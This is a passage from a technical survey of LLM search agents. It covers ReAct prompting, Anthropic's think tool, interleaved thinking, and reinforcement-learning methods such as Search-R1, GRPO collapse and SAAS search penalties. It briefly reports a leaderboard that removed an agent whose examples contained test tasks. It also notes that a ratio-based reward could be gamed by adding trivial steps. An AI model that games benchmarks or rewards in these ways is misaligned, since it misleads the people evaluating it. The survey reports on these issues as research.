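Verma and colleagues think ReAct's performance comes from the similarity between the examples and the task. They tested this by changing the examples but not the games. In one version, they replaced 36 names of objects and places with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet". In others, they gave the examples a different goal and some pointless extra steps, or had the player go straight to the object as if it already knew where to look. They also took one or both examples from another type of task, or included one example of each of the six types.

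| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| Synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50.0 |
| New goal, pointless steps | 30.0 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 46.6 |
| Shortest solution | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50.0 | 43.3 |
| All six task types | 32.0 | too long | 23.3 | 50.0 |
| One from another task | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60.0 |
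| Both from another task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

Most of these changes affected different models differently. Synonyms cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate to almost zero, perhaps because the model copied names that the game doesn't recognise, but they didn't hurt GPT-3.5-Instruct. But every model's success rate fell sharply when both examples came from another task (last row).

This collapse may have happened because the agents never saw the commands they needed. In the pairings that Verma and colleagues print, an agent that had to heat something saw two examples of putting something somewhere, and an agent that had to clean something saw two examples of cooling. Apart from the examples, the standard prompt contains only an instruction to interact with a household, and reasoning alone won't reveal the exact wording that a game accepts.

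A further test largely avoids this problem. When the examples showed how to put one object somewhere and the task was to put two objects there, GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9%. The examples contained every command the agent needed, and it only had to repeat the procedure, so the drop shows a real failure to generalise, at least in a model of that period.

But similar examples can't explain why PaLM scored 71% with thoughts and 45% without them, because its ReAct and Act-only prompts used the same games. Similarity may explain why either prompt worked at all, but the difference has to come from the thoughts, either those in the examples or those PaLM wrote.

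### What happens when the agent has to search

Neither version of the study tested question answering with search, and Verma and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only this kind of planning. This matters because an agent can plan a whole ALFWorld game in advance, at least in outline. On the Apple Remote question, a plan written at the start could include the step "find out what else controls the program", but the agent would have to wait until after the first search to fill in the name Front Row, either in a thought or directly in the query.

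Two studies from 2026 tested thinking in search loops. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used Search-R1 in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*. Search-R1 trains a search agent by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a reward for right answers. Its usual prompt requires the model to reason in marked think sections whenever it gets new information. Xu and colleagues trained the same models with a prompt that omits this requirement and instructs them to use the search results directly.

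Across seven collections of questions, the average exact match rose from 40.3% to 42.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 28.9% to 29.7% for one with 3 billion. For the larger model, HotpotQA improved from 36.1% to 42.7%, but two other multi-hop collections got slightly worse. The overall gains are small, but they suggest that a trained search agent can manage without compulsory thoughts. Xu and colleagues also found that answers with longer reasoning were more often wrong. That alone doesn't show that reasoning does harm, since harder questions probably lead to both more reasoning and more mistakes.

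In *Learning to Program Retrievals* (2026), the effect of switching on a model's thinking mode depended on whether the agent had had this training. It generally helped agents that were only prompted, often most on multi-hop questions, but Search-R1's average score fell slightly. Agents trained with thinking switched on ran fewer searches and used many more tokens for reasoning, which is a disadvantage when the missing fact is in a document the agent hasn't opened.

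This fits Hanna and Corrado's account quite well. A prompted model may need a thought to get from a search result to a sensible next query, while a trained model may have learned to take that step directly. But the thinking also took the place of searches, so this isn't a clean test of the theory.

### A tool that does nothing

In March 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, brought back the think action as a tool. Developers give a model tools by describing functions that it can call, each with a name, an explanation and some inputs. The model writes a call, and the developer's program runs the function and returns the result. In Anthropic's *The "think" tool*, the function is called `think` and its only input is the text of the thought. According to its description, the tool doesn't obtain new information or change the database, and only adds the thought to a log. The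 description suggests using it for complex reasoning or as a kind of memory.

The think tool has a description but no function behind it. Willison (2025), in *The "think" tool*, calls it a no-op, a programmer's term for an operation that has no effect. The thought stays in the context, as in ReAct.

Anthropic tested the tool on τ-bench (tau-bench), which simulates customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks things up in a database and changes records there, while following a written policy. For example, a customer might want to move a flight to another city when the policy forbids changes to the cheapest tickets. The benchmark has an airline part and an easier retail part.

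The main measure, called pass^k, is the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all of $k$ separate attempts. With $k=1$ it is the ordinary success rate, and with $k=5$ it rewards consistency. These are the scores from Anthropic's tables for Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| Setting | Airline, k=1 | Airline, k=5 | Retail, k=1 | Retail, k=5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 0.332 | 0.100 | 0.783 | 0.583 |
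| Extended thinking | 0.412 | 0.160 | 0.770 | 0.548 |
| Think tool | 0.404 | 0.100 | 0.812 | 0.626 |
| Think tool and optimised prompt | 0.584 | 0.340 | – | – |

Extended thinking is a built-in feature that has the model reason before it starts its response. Anthropic's text gives slightly different figures for the main airline result, a rise from 0.370 to 0.570, and doesn't explain the difference.

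Most of that rise came with the optimised prompt. In the table's airline results, the tool alone added 7 points and the prompt added another 18. With the tool alone, the chance of succeeding five times out of five stayed at 0.100. Anthropic states that the improvements lasted up to $k=5$, which is true for retail tasks and for airline tasks with the optimised prompt, but not for airline tasks with the tool alone.

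The optimised prompt tells the model to use the think tool before acting on new results, listing the rules that apply, checking that it has all the information it needs, and making sure its plan follows the policy. Two examples, one for a cancellation and one for a booking with checked bags, show what to write and include specific rules, such as how many free bags each kind of member gets and how many gift cards a customer can use. This is much like the advice in ReAct's ALFWorld examples, and here too the advice itself may account for some of the gain. Anthropic didn't report a run with the optimised prompt and no think tool, or with the prompt and extended thinking, so we can't tell how much of the 18-point gain needed the tool.

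Examples can also raise scores on this benchmark by including tasks from the test. In December 2025 *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard hosted at Princeton, removed all results from one agent because its file of examples contained such tasks. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's prompt had this problem.

The retail gain is smaller but easier to attribute to the tool, because the tool came without an optimised prompt. Success rose from 0.783 to 0.812, while extended thinking scored slightly below the baseline.

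Anthropic also tried a version of the tool on SWE-bench, where a model fixes bugs in real software projects. Across 30 runs with the tool and 144 without it, the tool improved performance by 1.6% on average. The gain is small but very unlikely to come from chance variation between runs ($p < 0.001$). Here too the tool came with advice, as its description included instructions to brainstorm several ways of fixing a bug and assess which would be simplest and most effective.

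Anthropic found no improvement when the task needed only one tool call or several simultaneous calls, or when the instructions were simple and the model's normal behaviour was good enough. This makes sense because a single call or a set of simultaneous calls gives the model no earlier results to think about, and with simple instructions the model already acts well without the thought. The thoughts still use tokens in both cases.

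### Reasoning between tool calls

Anthropic later added a notice to the post recommending extended thinking over the think tool in most cases, because extended thinking had improved and now offered similar benefits with better performance. The notice included no new test results. A plausible reason for the change is that the think tool had made up for a limit of extended thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's example code, that model's extended thinking happened before the first tool call and didn't resume when the results came back. Without a think tool, an airline agent could think about a customer's request but not about the booking it had just looked up.

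Interleaved thinking closed this gap by letting the model reason between each tool result and the next call. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, developers using the Claude 4 models had to request it with a setting dated May 2025. Newer models do it automatically under what Anthropic calls adaptive thinking, in which the model decides whether to think and for how long. Open models such as Kimi K2 Thinking and MiniMax M2 also have the feature, according to *Interleaved Thinking*, a guide for vLLM, a program that runs open models.

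The loop is still very close to ReAct's, but the reasoning now comes in a separate block that the program must send back unchanged with the tool result. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that developers get at most a summary of this reasoning, and that most recent models return an empty block by default. The full text is sent encrypted, so developers can no longer read the exact thought that preceded a bad command, as anyone could with ReAct.

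A program can also lose the reasoning by accident. MiniMax (2025), the Chinese company behind MiniMax M2, noticed that many developers were returning the tool results without the model's earlier reasoning. It measured what this cost:

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, customer service | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp, hard web searches | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA, general assistant tasks | 75.7 | 67.9 |
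| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 69.4 | 67.2 |

The losses range from 2 points on software repair to 23 on customer service. BrowseComp is the most relevant test for a search agent, and the loss there is large, at almost 13 points. One explanation is that the reasoning contains plans and partial conclusions that the model would otherwise have to work out again from the raw results. MiniMax favours this explanation, but M2 may also do badly because its own commands with the reasoning removed are unfamiliar input. M2 still reasoned before each new action in both conditions, so the test doesn't show how it would perform without any reasoning.

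Running that comparison on the strongest Claude models has become difficult. Developers can't turn off thinking in Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5, though these models may skip it on easy requests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 lets developers turn off the thinking at the start of a response, but it still writes short progress updates between tool calls. Developers can turn off thinking in the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at its lower effort settings, so they could still run something close to an Act-only test on that model.

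## Search-R1: learning the loop by reinforcement learning

Most of the agents described so far learned the loop from a prompt, and the fine-tuned PaLM models copied trajectories that a larger model had produced. Reinforcement learning doesn't need trajectories to copy. The model attempts a question, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the text that led to right answers more likely and the text that led to wrong answers less likely. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train small open models to search Wikipedia, and many later studies use its agent as a baseline.

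### Four tags and four actions

In a Search-R1 trajectory, the model writes its reasoning in think tags, its queries in search tags and its final answer in answer tags, and the program inserts search results in information tags. These four kinds of segment are ReAct's thought, search command, finish command and observation under different names.

The instruction template is a single paragraph without worked examples. It requires the model to write out its thoughts, allows any number of searches when the model lacks knowledge, and requests an answer without explanation once no more information is needed. Jin and colleagues left out advice on how to search or check results to see which habits training would produce by itself.

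The program that runs a trajectory is close to Yao's:

```
y = empty                               # the trajectory so far

repeat up to B times:                   # B = 4, the action budget
    text = model(question + y)          # halt after a query or an answer
    y = y + text

    if text contains a search query:
        y = y + top 3 passages          # in information tags
    else if text contains an answer:
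        return y
    else:                               # invalid action
        y = y + "My action is not correct. Let me rethink."

return y                                # no answer, so no reward
```

The search engine, E5, compares the meaning of the query with that of each passage in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so the model doesn't have to guess exact titles as ReAct did. The "rethink" message is in the first person and reads like something the model might have written. Invalid actions and the answer both count toward the limit of four actions, so the model can search at most three times before answering.

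One of the printed runs uses all four actions. The question asks for the city and state where the singer behind the fragrance Curious was born. A model given the same kind of training without a search engine assumes the singer is Beyoncé and answers "Houston". The Search-R1 model looks up the fragrance and finds Britney Spears, then looks up her birthplace and finds McComb, Mississippi. It then searches for the location of McComb, Mississippi, before giving it as the answer. Jin and colleagues describe this third search as self-verification. But in the thought before it, the model plans to find out which city and state McComb, Mississippi is, so the search looks more like a wasted one.

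### Turning a right answer into a training signal

The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Jin and colleagues gave no reward for following the format or for finding useful passages. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x;\mathcal{R})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x;\mathcal{R})\right]$$

where $x$ is a question, $y$ a trajectory, $\mathcal{R}$ the search engine and $r$ the reward. The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It uses the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. With $\beta = 0.001$ the penalty is light.

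Learning from a reward requires estimating how much better or worse a trajectory did than expected. This difference is called the advantage, and Jin and colleagues tried two ways of estimating it. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second model, the critic, to predict the final reward from any point in a trajectory. With Search-R1's settings, a token's advantage is roughly the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has the model attempt the same question several times and uses the average reward of those attempts as the expected reward, so it needs no critic.

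Both methods then raise or lower the probability of each token according to its advantage, within limits. If $\rho_t$ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and $A_t$ is its advantage, the token adds

$$\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A_t\right)$$

to the quantity that training maximises. Once a good token has become 20% more likely, or a bad one 20% less likely, the same batch of trajectories gives no reason to push it further.

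### Five attempts at one question

Suppose a model attempts the Apple Remote question five times, the group size Jin and colleagues used with GRPO. The first two attempts, or rollouts, end in the right answer and the other three don't, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReSearch*, a similar method from the same period, write the advantage of rollout $i$ as

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

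The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each correct rollout has an advantage of $0.6/0.49 \approx +1.22$ and each wrong one has an advantage of $-0.4/0.49 \approx -0.82$. Every token the model wrote in a rollout has that rollout's advantage.

This calculation doesn't include the number of searches. If one correct rollout searched once and the other, under a higher search limit, searched four times, both get +1.22. The reward therefore gives the model no incentive to search less, which is one source of the unnecessary searching that later methods are designed to reduce. The same is true with PPO. In Hanna and Corrado's account of thinking, each step of delay shrank the eventual reward, but Jin and colleagues set this discount factor to 1, so delay doesn't reduce the reward.

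(The length of a rollout does have a small effect. In the GRPO formula, each rollout's total is divided by the number of tokens the model wrote, so each token gets a stronger push in a short right rollout than in a long one, and a weaker penalty in a long wrong rollout than in a short one. But this depends on how much the model writes, not on how often it searches.)

Right answers reached by bad reasoning also earn full credit. Chen and colleagues show a training run on a question about who won the 2018 presidential election in the country where Martín Ramírez Pech's party operates. The first search returns a different Martín Ramírez. The model identifies the mismatch and rewrites the query, which they present as a sign of reflection. The second search returns passages about Mexican politics, and the model infers that Ramírez Pech belongs to the Labor Party, though the printed excerpts don't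 connect him with it. The answer is still right because any Mexican party would lead to the same election.

If all five rollouts are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model with a 10% chance of answering correctly fails all five rollouts about 59% of the time, because $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. *InfoFlow* (Luo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem on questions that need long searches. Before training, its agent failed all four attempts on 76.7% of the questions. Fine-tuning on about 3,450 successful trajectories cut this to 46%. During reinforcement learning, *InfoFlow* also gave partial rewards for finding intermediate facts and inserted a prepared query when a run exceeded a set number of turns.

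### Leaving the retrieved text out

A trajectory mixes text the model wrote with passages the search engine returned. Without a correction, the update would treat both alike. It would make the model more likely to write the Wikipedia passages itself after a right answer and less likely after a wrong one, and neither change would help it choose a query. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this as training the model on text it had no control over.

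Search-R1 masks the retrieved tokens. Each token gets a marker $I_t$, which is 1 if the model wrote it and 0 if it came from the search engine, and only tokens with $I_t = 1$ count towards the update. The retrieved passages stay in the context, so they still influence what the model writes next. With PPO, masking raised average exact match from 0.343 to 0.431 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.262 to 0.303 for a 3-billion-parameter model. The larger model improved on all seven test collections.

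Learning from what the environment returns can still help a model during imitation, the training stage before reinforcement learning. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) studied this stage in agents that type commands into a computer terminal. Agents that had learned to predict the terminal's output as well as the commands kept more variety in the later parts of their commands, such as file paths and options. Agents that had learned only the commands became worse than the untrained model at predicting the output, and did worse after reinforcement learning. These results are compatible with Search-R1's, because in imitation the model learns what a command is likely to return, whereas an unmasked reinforcement update would raise or lower the probability of a passage according to whether the final answer was right.

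### Results on seven collections

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. They tested them on those two collections and five others. Three of the seven mostly ask for a single fact, and the other four are multi-hop. Each size came in two variants, a base model that has only learned to continue text and an instruct model with further training in following instructions. These are the average exact-match scores, with PPO as the training method for Search-R1:

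| Method | 7B | 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.181 | 0.134 |
| IRCoT | 0.239 | 0.181 |
| Search-o1 | 0.206 | 0.255 |
| Single-pass retrieval | 0.304 | 0.270 |
| Reinforcement learning without search (base) | 0.276 | 0.229 |
| Search-R1 (base) | 0.431 | 0.303 |
| Search-R1 (instruct) | 0.385 | 0.325 |

IRCoT and Search-o1, which prompt a model to alternate reasoning with searches without training it to do so, scored lower than single-pass retrieval at both of the small model sizes. Xu and colleagues found the same when they ran an untrained 7B model in Search-R1's own pipeline, where it scored 0.172. Their trained version scored 0.403, below the published 0.431, and they note that other groups also had trouble reproducing the result.

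Jin and colleagues report average gains over retrieval baselines of 41% for the 7B model and 20% for the 3B model. Both headline figures compare the better variant at each size with single-pass retrieval: the base variant at 7B (0.431 against 0.304) and the instruct variant at 3B (0.325 against 0.270). The 7B instruct variant gained 27% and the 3B base variant gained 12%.

The 3B base model hardly learned multi-hop search. On the four multi-hop collections it averaged 0.174, against 0.152 for single-pass retrieval and 0.187 for the same model trained without a search engine. The 7B base model averaged 0.361. The small model probably did poorly because reinforcement learning had taught it to search only once per question, as in single-pass retrieval. Xu and colleagues saw a 3B model search only once on both easy and hard questions, with every training algorithm they tried.

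Some of Search-R1's lead comes from being trained at all, rather than from reinforcement learning. A fairer baseline is rejection sampling, which trains the model to copy its own successful trajectories, much as Yao and colleagues did with PaLM. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) lists a score of 0.348 for rejection sampling on the 7B instruct model, about halfway between single-pass retrieval and the 0.396 that Search-R1 reached on the same model with GRPO.

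Training on exact match also teaches a model to phrase its answers the way the references do, which could inflate the scores. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that phrasing isn't the main source of the gain. They trained 7B and 32B models on about 20,000 questions from MuSiQue, one of the four multi-hop collections, and tested them on all four. At 7B, ReSearch beat the best prompted baseline by an average of 15.8 points on exact match and 17.6 points when another language model judged correctness. The number of searches per question grew steadily during training, although the reward included no bonus for searching more.

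### Why GRPO training collapses

Jin and colleagues found that GRPO learned faster than PPO but that its reward eventually collapsed. They judged the two methods comparable in final performance. This is fair for three of their four models, where GRPO led by about a point, but on the 7B base model GRPO scored 0.350 and PPO 0.431.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trace the collapse to the shared advantage. When a rollout starts with a good query but goes wrong later, GRPO penalises the query along with everything else, and this happens more often as the model improves. In one training run, about 60% of the wrong rollouts at step 140 began with a search that returned the same passages as a right rollout. The model was repeatedly penalised for good first searches, became less sure of them, and eventually produced random tokens.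 All four models they trained collapsed within 300 steps.

Their fix adds a penalty whenever an update makes an action less likely in a rollout that did at least as well as its group's average. With the same right-or-wrong reward, this raised the 7B base model's score from 0.350 to 0.480, well above the PPO result. The 3B base model rose from 0.312 to 0.360 but still searched only once, so Deng and colleagues weakened the protection for its answer tokens to discourage early answers, and its score reached 0.440. That beat Jin and colleagues' score for the 7B model, so the 3B model's poor multi-hop results came at least partly from the training method rather than its size.

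*Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) addresses the same problem by scoring each search from 0 to 1 by the documents it finds. A larger model judged a sample of the steps and rated 83% of those with the top score helpful, compared with 17% of those with a score of 0. The score is therefore a decent guide to which searches in a failed rollout deserve credit, though it misses some helpful ones.

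REINFORCE, an older algorithm, avoids the problem more simply by using the reward itself, without subtracting an average. A wrong rollout has a reward of zero, so it doesn't change the model except through the drift penalty, and a good query in a failed run isn't penalized for the wrong answer. This may be why smaller groups did better in Jin and colleagues' tests of GRPO on the 7B base model. Groups of five averaged 0.350, groups of three 0.363, and groups of one, which amount to REINFORCE, 0.410.

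Xu and colleagues compared all three algorithms on a 7B model with the prompt that doesn't require thoughts:

| Algorithm | Exact match | Searches, single-fact questions | Searches, multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.437 | 1.02 | 1.68 |
| PPO | 0.422 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| GRPO | 0.433 | 1.03 | 1.84 |

The reward and the data were the same, so the differences in search habits must come from the algorithms. The agent trained with PPO searched about twice regardless of the question, while the other two learned to search less on easy questions. PPO and REINFORCE both scored 0.520 on the single-fact questions, so PPO's second search did not improve its score there. Xu and colleagues suspect that PPO's critic has trouble predicting a reward that arrives only at the end, and so fails to penalize redundant searches.

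### Adding to the reward

Jin and colleagues left out a reward for correct formatting because their trained model already followed the format well. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) revisited this choice in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*. They gave a small reward to wrong answers in the right format and took the same amount off the reward for right answers in the wrong format. Under PPO training, the 3B base model's average score rose from 0.303 to 0.389, and its score on Bamboogle, a small multi-hop collection, rose from 0.088 to 0.323.

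The format reward has mixed results in the paper's table, although the paper concludes that it consistently helps. The 7B base model barely changed with PPO (0.431 to 0.434), the 7B instruct model got worse with both algorithms, and the 14B base model got worse with PPO. The reward is most useful for a model that hasn't yet learned to call the search engine properly.

The same study tested giving the model a bonus for a wrong answer if the retrieved passages contained the right one. With PPO, the bonus lowered the 3B base model's score from 0.389 to 0.340. The other results changed by 0.015 or less, mostly downwards. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that rewarding the final answer is enough to teach good queries.

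Partial credit for the answer can also make training worse. Many later systems replaced exact match with F1, which measures how many words the answer shares with the reference. Xu and colleagues found that training with F1 was less stable and produced a lower average (0.391 against 0.422), because the model increasingly stopped giving answers. They point out that giving no answer earns zero, just as a wrong answer does, but that can't be the whole explanation because it is also true of exact match. Subtracting 0.1 for not answering and 0.1 for not searching fixed the problem and raised the average to 0.429.

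### The starting model and the search engine

A model that already reasons well can be a worse starting point. Jin and colleagues' empirical study compared the 7B base model with a version of Qwen trained to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. With PPO, the reasoning-trained model scored 0.344 and the base model 0.434. With GRPO, the reasoning-trained model's training collapsed and it scored 0.100. It rarely called the search engine early in training, so it had few successful searches to learn from. Larger general-purpose models did better, up to 32 billion parameters, but each increase in size helped less.

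The search engine used in training made a large difference:

| Search engine in training and testing | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| Random passages | 0.241 |
| BM25 (matches words) | 0.352 |
| E5, approximate search | 0.379 |
| E5, exact search | 0.430 |

With random passages, the agent soon learned not to search, so 0.241 is roughly what this model could get from memory after training. The other 19 points of the best score came from useful passages. With BM25, the agent gradually searched more often to make up for poor results. But the order in the table doesn't hold for every kind of question. On HotpotQA, agents using BM25 scored 0.404 and those using approximate E5 search scored 0.372.

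An agent can also switch to a better search engine after training. On a sample of SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, the agent trained on exact E5 search scored 0.265 with the same engine and 0.603 with Google. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the switch made almost no difference. Retrieving more passages per search doesn't always help. In the original Search-R1 experiments, agents trained with one, three and five passages per query averaged 0.375, 0.431 and 0.400. The average may have fallen at five because the extra passages were often irrelevant.

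### Training search and answering separately

Wang and colleagues argue that rewarding the final answer is not enough to teach good searching. They trained a 3B instruct model with exact match as the only reward, and 23.4% of its trajectories had at least one of three faults: not searching, repeating a query, or sending an invalid one. The model answered correctly in 20% of the faulty trajectories and 52% of the others. Harder questions probably explain some of that gap, since they would cause both more faults and more wrong answers. Two thirds of the trajectories in which the search failed to find the answer had none of these faults, so avoiding them is only a small part of searching well.

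The DeSA method trains a model in two stages. In the first, the reward is 1 if the right answer appears anywhere in the retrieved passages, whatever the model then answers. In the second, the reward is exact match on the final answer. The share of faulty trajectories fell to 14.6% after the first stage and 7% after the second. At 3B, the average score was 0.363, against 0.336 for Search-R1 with GRPO on the same model. At 7B, it was 0.418 against 0.396. Adding the two rewards together in a single stage gave 0.350 at 3B.

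The first stage has to be short. After about 50 steps, the model's searches kept improving but its answers abruptly got worse, because the reward didn't depend on the answer. Runs that switched to the second stage after this point needed much more training to recover.

Other methods separate searching from answering further. In its second stage, *QAgent* (2025) gives the agent's passages to another model, whose weights don't change, and rewards the agent according to that model's answer, so the agent can't raise its reward by wording answers better. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) trains a searcher and an answerer as separate roles. The searcher gets rewards during the search and learns by PPO, while the answerer, which may decline to answer, learns by GRPO.

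The evidence that separate training raises scores is weaker than Wang and colleagues suggest. Their baseline is the published result for GRPO, whose training tends to collapse. After Deng and colleagues stabilised GRPO, the same 3B and 7B instruct models reached 0.441 and 0.483 with exact match as the only reward, far above DeSA's scores. But Deng and colleagues didn't count repeated or missing searches, so their agents may still have searched wastefully.

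## SAAS: training an agent to stop searching

Rewarding a search agent only for correct answers encourages it to search but not to stop. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects an agent during training, then changed the reward so that some searches lower the agent's score. Compared with training on answers alone, their method reduced a 7B agent's searches from 2.94 to 0.97 per question, while its average accuracy fell from 50.2% to 48.7%.

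### Two kinds of wasted search

An unnecessary search looks up something the model could have answered from memory, such as the year Apple was founded. A redundant search comes after the agent has found the evidence it needs, like Search-R1's third query in the Britney Spears run. To avoid both, an agent has to judge what the model knows and what it has found so far.

An agent can search when it doesn't need to and also fail to search when it should. In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a 7B Search-R1 agent on four multi-hop collections. It could have answered 27.7% of its own queries without searching, yet about 34% of the steps where it didn't search contained errors. Making this agent search less across the board would fix the unnecessary searches but make these errors more common.

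Tang and colleagues trained an agent with a reward only for the final answer and tracked both kinds of waste. By step 50, the agent searched in almost every trajectory, even for questions the model could answer from memory. The share of searches that were redundant rose throughout training, to about half. This is probably because searching often helps on hard questions, so correct answers tend to come from trajectories that include searches. Training then makes searching more likely on all questions, including easy ones.

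The amount of waste depends on the training recipe, though. Xu and colleagues' GRPO agent, which also learned from right answers alone, had a habit of always searching, but it searched only about once per single-fact question.

### Why a fixed charge failed

Tang and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for each search, but the agent was less accurate than one trained without the penalty, and its training collapsed around step 250. The number of searches fell sharply at the same time, so the researchers conclude that the agent was skipping searches it needed.

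The arithmetic of GRPO shows how this can happen. Suppose four rollouts all give a wrong answer after 3, 2, 1 and 0 searches, and each search lowers the reward by 0.05 whether or not the answer is right. The rewards are −0.15, −0.10, −0.05 and 0. GRPO turns these into advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The rollout that guessed without searching gets a larger advantage than a right answer got in the Apple Remote example. On questions that the agent always gets wrong, it learns only to search less, even though these questions often need better searches.

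The search penalty may not be the only cause. Deng and colleagues saw GRPO search agents collapse within 300 steps without any such penalty. But in one of their failed rollouts, the model wrote a long stretch of nonsense before searching, which is a different symptom from no longer searching. The penalty was probably the main cause in Tang and colleagues' run, perhaps because it sped up an instability that was already there.

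A fixed rule also goes out of date during training. The share of questions the agent could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. Some of the increase may come from better guessing or phrasing rather than new knowledge, but a list of "questions that need a search" drawn up before training would still soon be wrong.

### Judging one search at a time

Two earlier methods, both baselines for SAAS, score the individual steps of a trajectory. *StepSearch* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) rewards each search for finding new information and penalises repetition. A search earns credit only if its passages are closer to the documents known to contain the evidence than those from any earlier search. It loses credit for passages the agent has already seen, so if one of three is a repeat, the penalty is 1/3. This targets redundant searches directly, but it needs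 training questions with known evidence documents. It also can't teach an agent to answer from memory, because the required format includes at least one search.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPRAG*, check for both too much and too little searching. For each search, they give the query to the model as a standalone question. If its answer from memory matches what the agent concluded after searching, the search was unnecessary. For each step without a search, another model checks the facts and the logic, and an error counts as a missing search. A right answer in the right format earns

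$$1 + 0.4 \times \frac{\text{good steps}}{\text{all steps}}$$

so a right answer with two good steps out of four earns 1.20, and one with no bad steps earns 1.40. A weakness of using a ratio is that an agent could raise it by adding trivial true statements as extra steps.

Wu and colleagues also trained 3B agents with each half of this bonus separately. Discouraging only unnecessary searches gave an accuracy of 58.8%, compared with 59.3% with no bonus, and raised the error rate in steps without a search from 47.5% to 52.7%. Discouraging the agents only from skipping necessary searches raised accuracy to 63.3%, and doing both raised it to 64.1%. Most of the gain in accuracy came from searching when it was needed.

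### How SAAS sets the penalty

For each training question, the current model makes eight attempts, four with the search engine and four without it. SAAS compares the two groups rather than judging individual steps, and assigns the question to one of three classes. The class determines the penalty for searching. The last column gives the reward for a fully correct answer after four searches, when the shortest correct attempt with search used two.

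| Class | Condition | Cost of searching | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search needed | At least two attempts without search are right | 0.05 for every search | 0.80 |
| Search needed | No attempt without search is right, and at least one with search is | 0.05 for every search beyond the minimum | 0.90 |
| Undetermined | Anything else | None | 1.00 |

The minimum sufficient search count, $N_{\min}$, is the smallest number of searches in any correct attempt from the group with search. In the middle row, the reward is

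$$1 - 0.05 \times (4 - 2) = 0.90$$

and the correct attempt with two searches earns the full 1.00. Wrong and partly right answers earn only their F1 score, with no charge for searching. If every attempt fails, the agent therefore gains nothing by having searched less, which removes the problem in the arithmetic above.

The effect of a 0.10 difference depends on the rest of the group. If the four attempts with search are this one, the two-search one and two failures, the advantages are +0.89 for the four-search attempt, +1.10 for the two-search attempt and −1.00 for each failure, so training still encourages the wasteful attempt. If all four attempts are right and the other three used two searches each, the wasteful attempt gets an advantage of −1.73. The penalty therefore mostly takes effect once the agent can answer a question reliably.

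It has no effect when no search is needed but all four attempts search exactly once. They all earn 0.95, so the agent can't learn from them that skipping the search would have been better. The agent may still learn this indirectly, because the attempts without search train the same model to answer from memory.

Training has two stages. In the first, the agent learns from the F1 score alone until its performance on held-out questions stops improving. The second stage adds the search penalties. During this stage of the 3B run, the average number of searches dropped from about 2 to below 1, while F1 dipped slightly and then held steady.

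### Accuracy and search counts

The table gives average scores for 7B instruct models over the seven collections that Search-R1 used. GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the reference, so the scores aren't comparable with the exact-match scores for Search-R1 in the previous section.

| Method | Accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 29.1 | 0 |
| Search-R1 | 42.9 | 1.25 |
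| Rejection sampling | 45.7 | 1.56 |
| StepSearch | 47.6 | 1.69 |
| SAAS | 48.7 | 0.97 |
| HiPRAG | 49.8 | 2.19 |
| GRPO, answer reward only | 50.2 | 2.94 |

SAAS scores within about a point of HiPRAG with fewer than half as many searches. With a 3B model, it scores higher than HiPRAG (45.8% against 43.6%) and searches less (1.13 searches against 1.89).

The search counts of the older methods vary a lot between reruns. Sun, Chong and colleagues (2026) also reran the 7B instruct versions of Search-R1 and HiPRAG for *AutoSearch*, and got 2.24 and 1.39 searches per question. HiPRAG searched less than Search-R1 in their tests but more in Tang and colleagues' tests. The GRPO agent in the last row is a safer comparison for SAAS because the same team trained both with the same setup.

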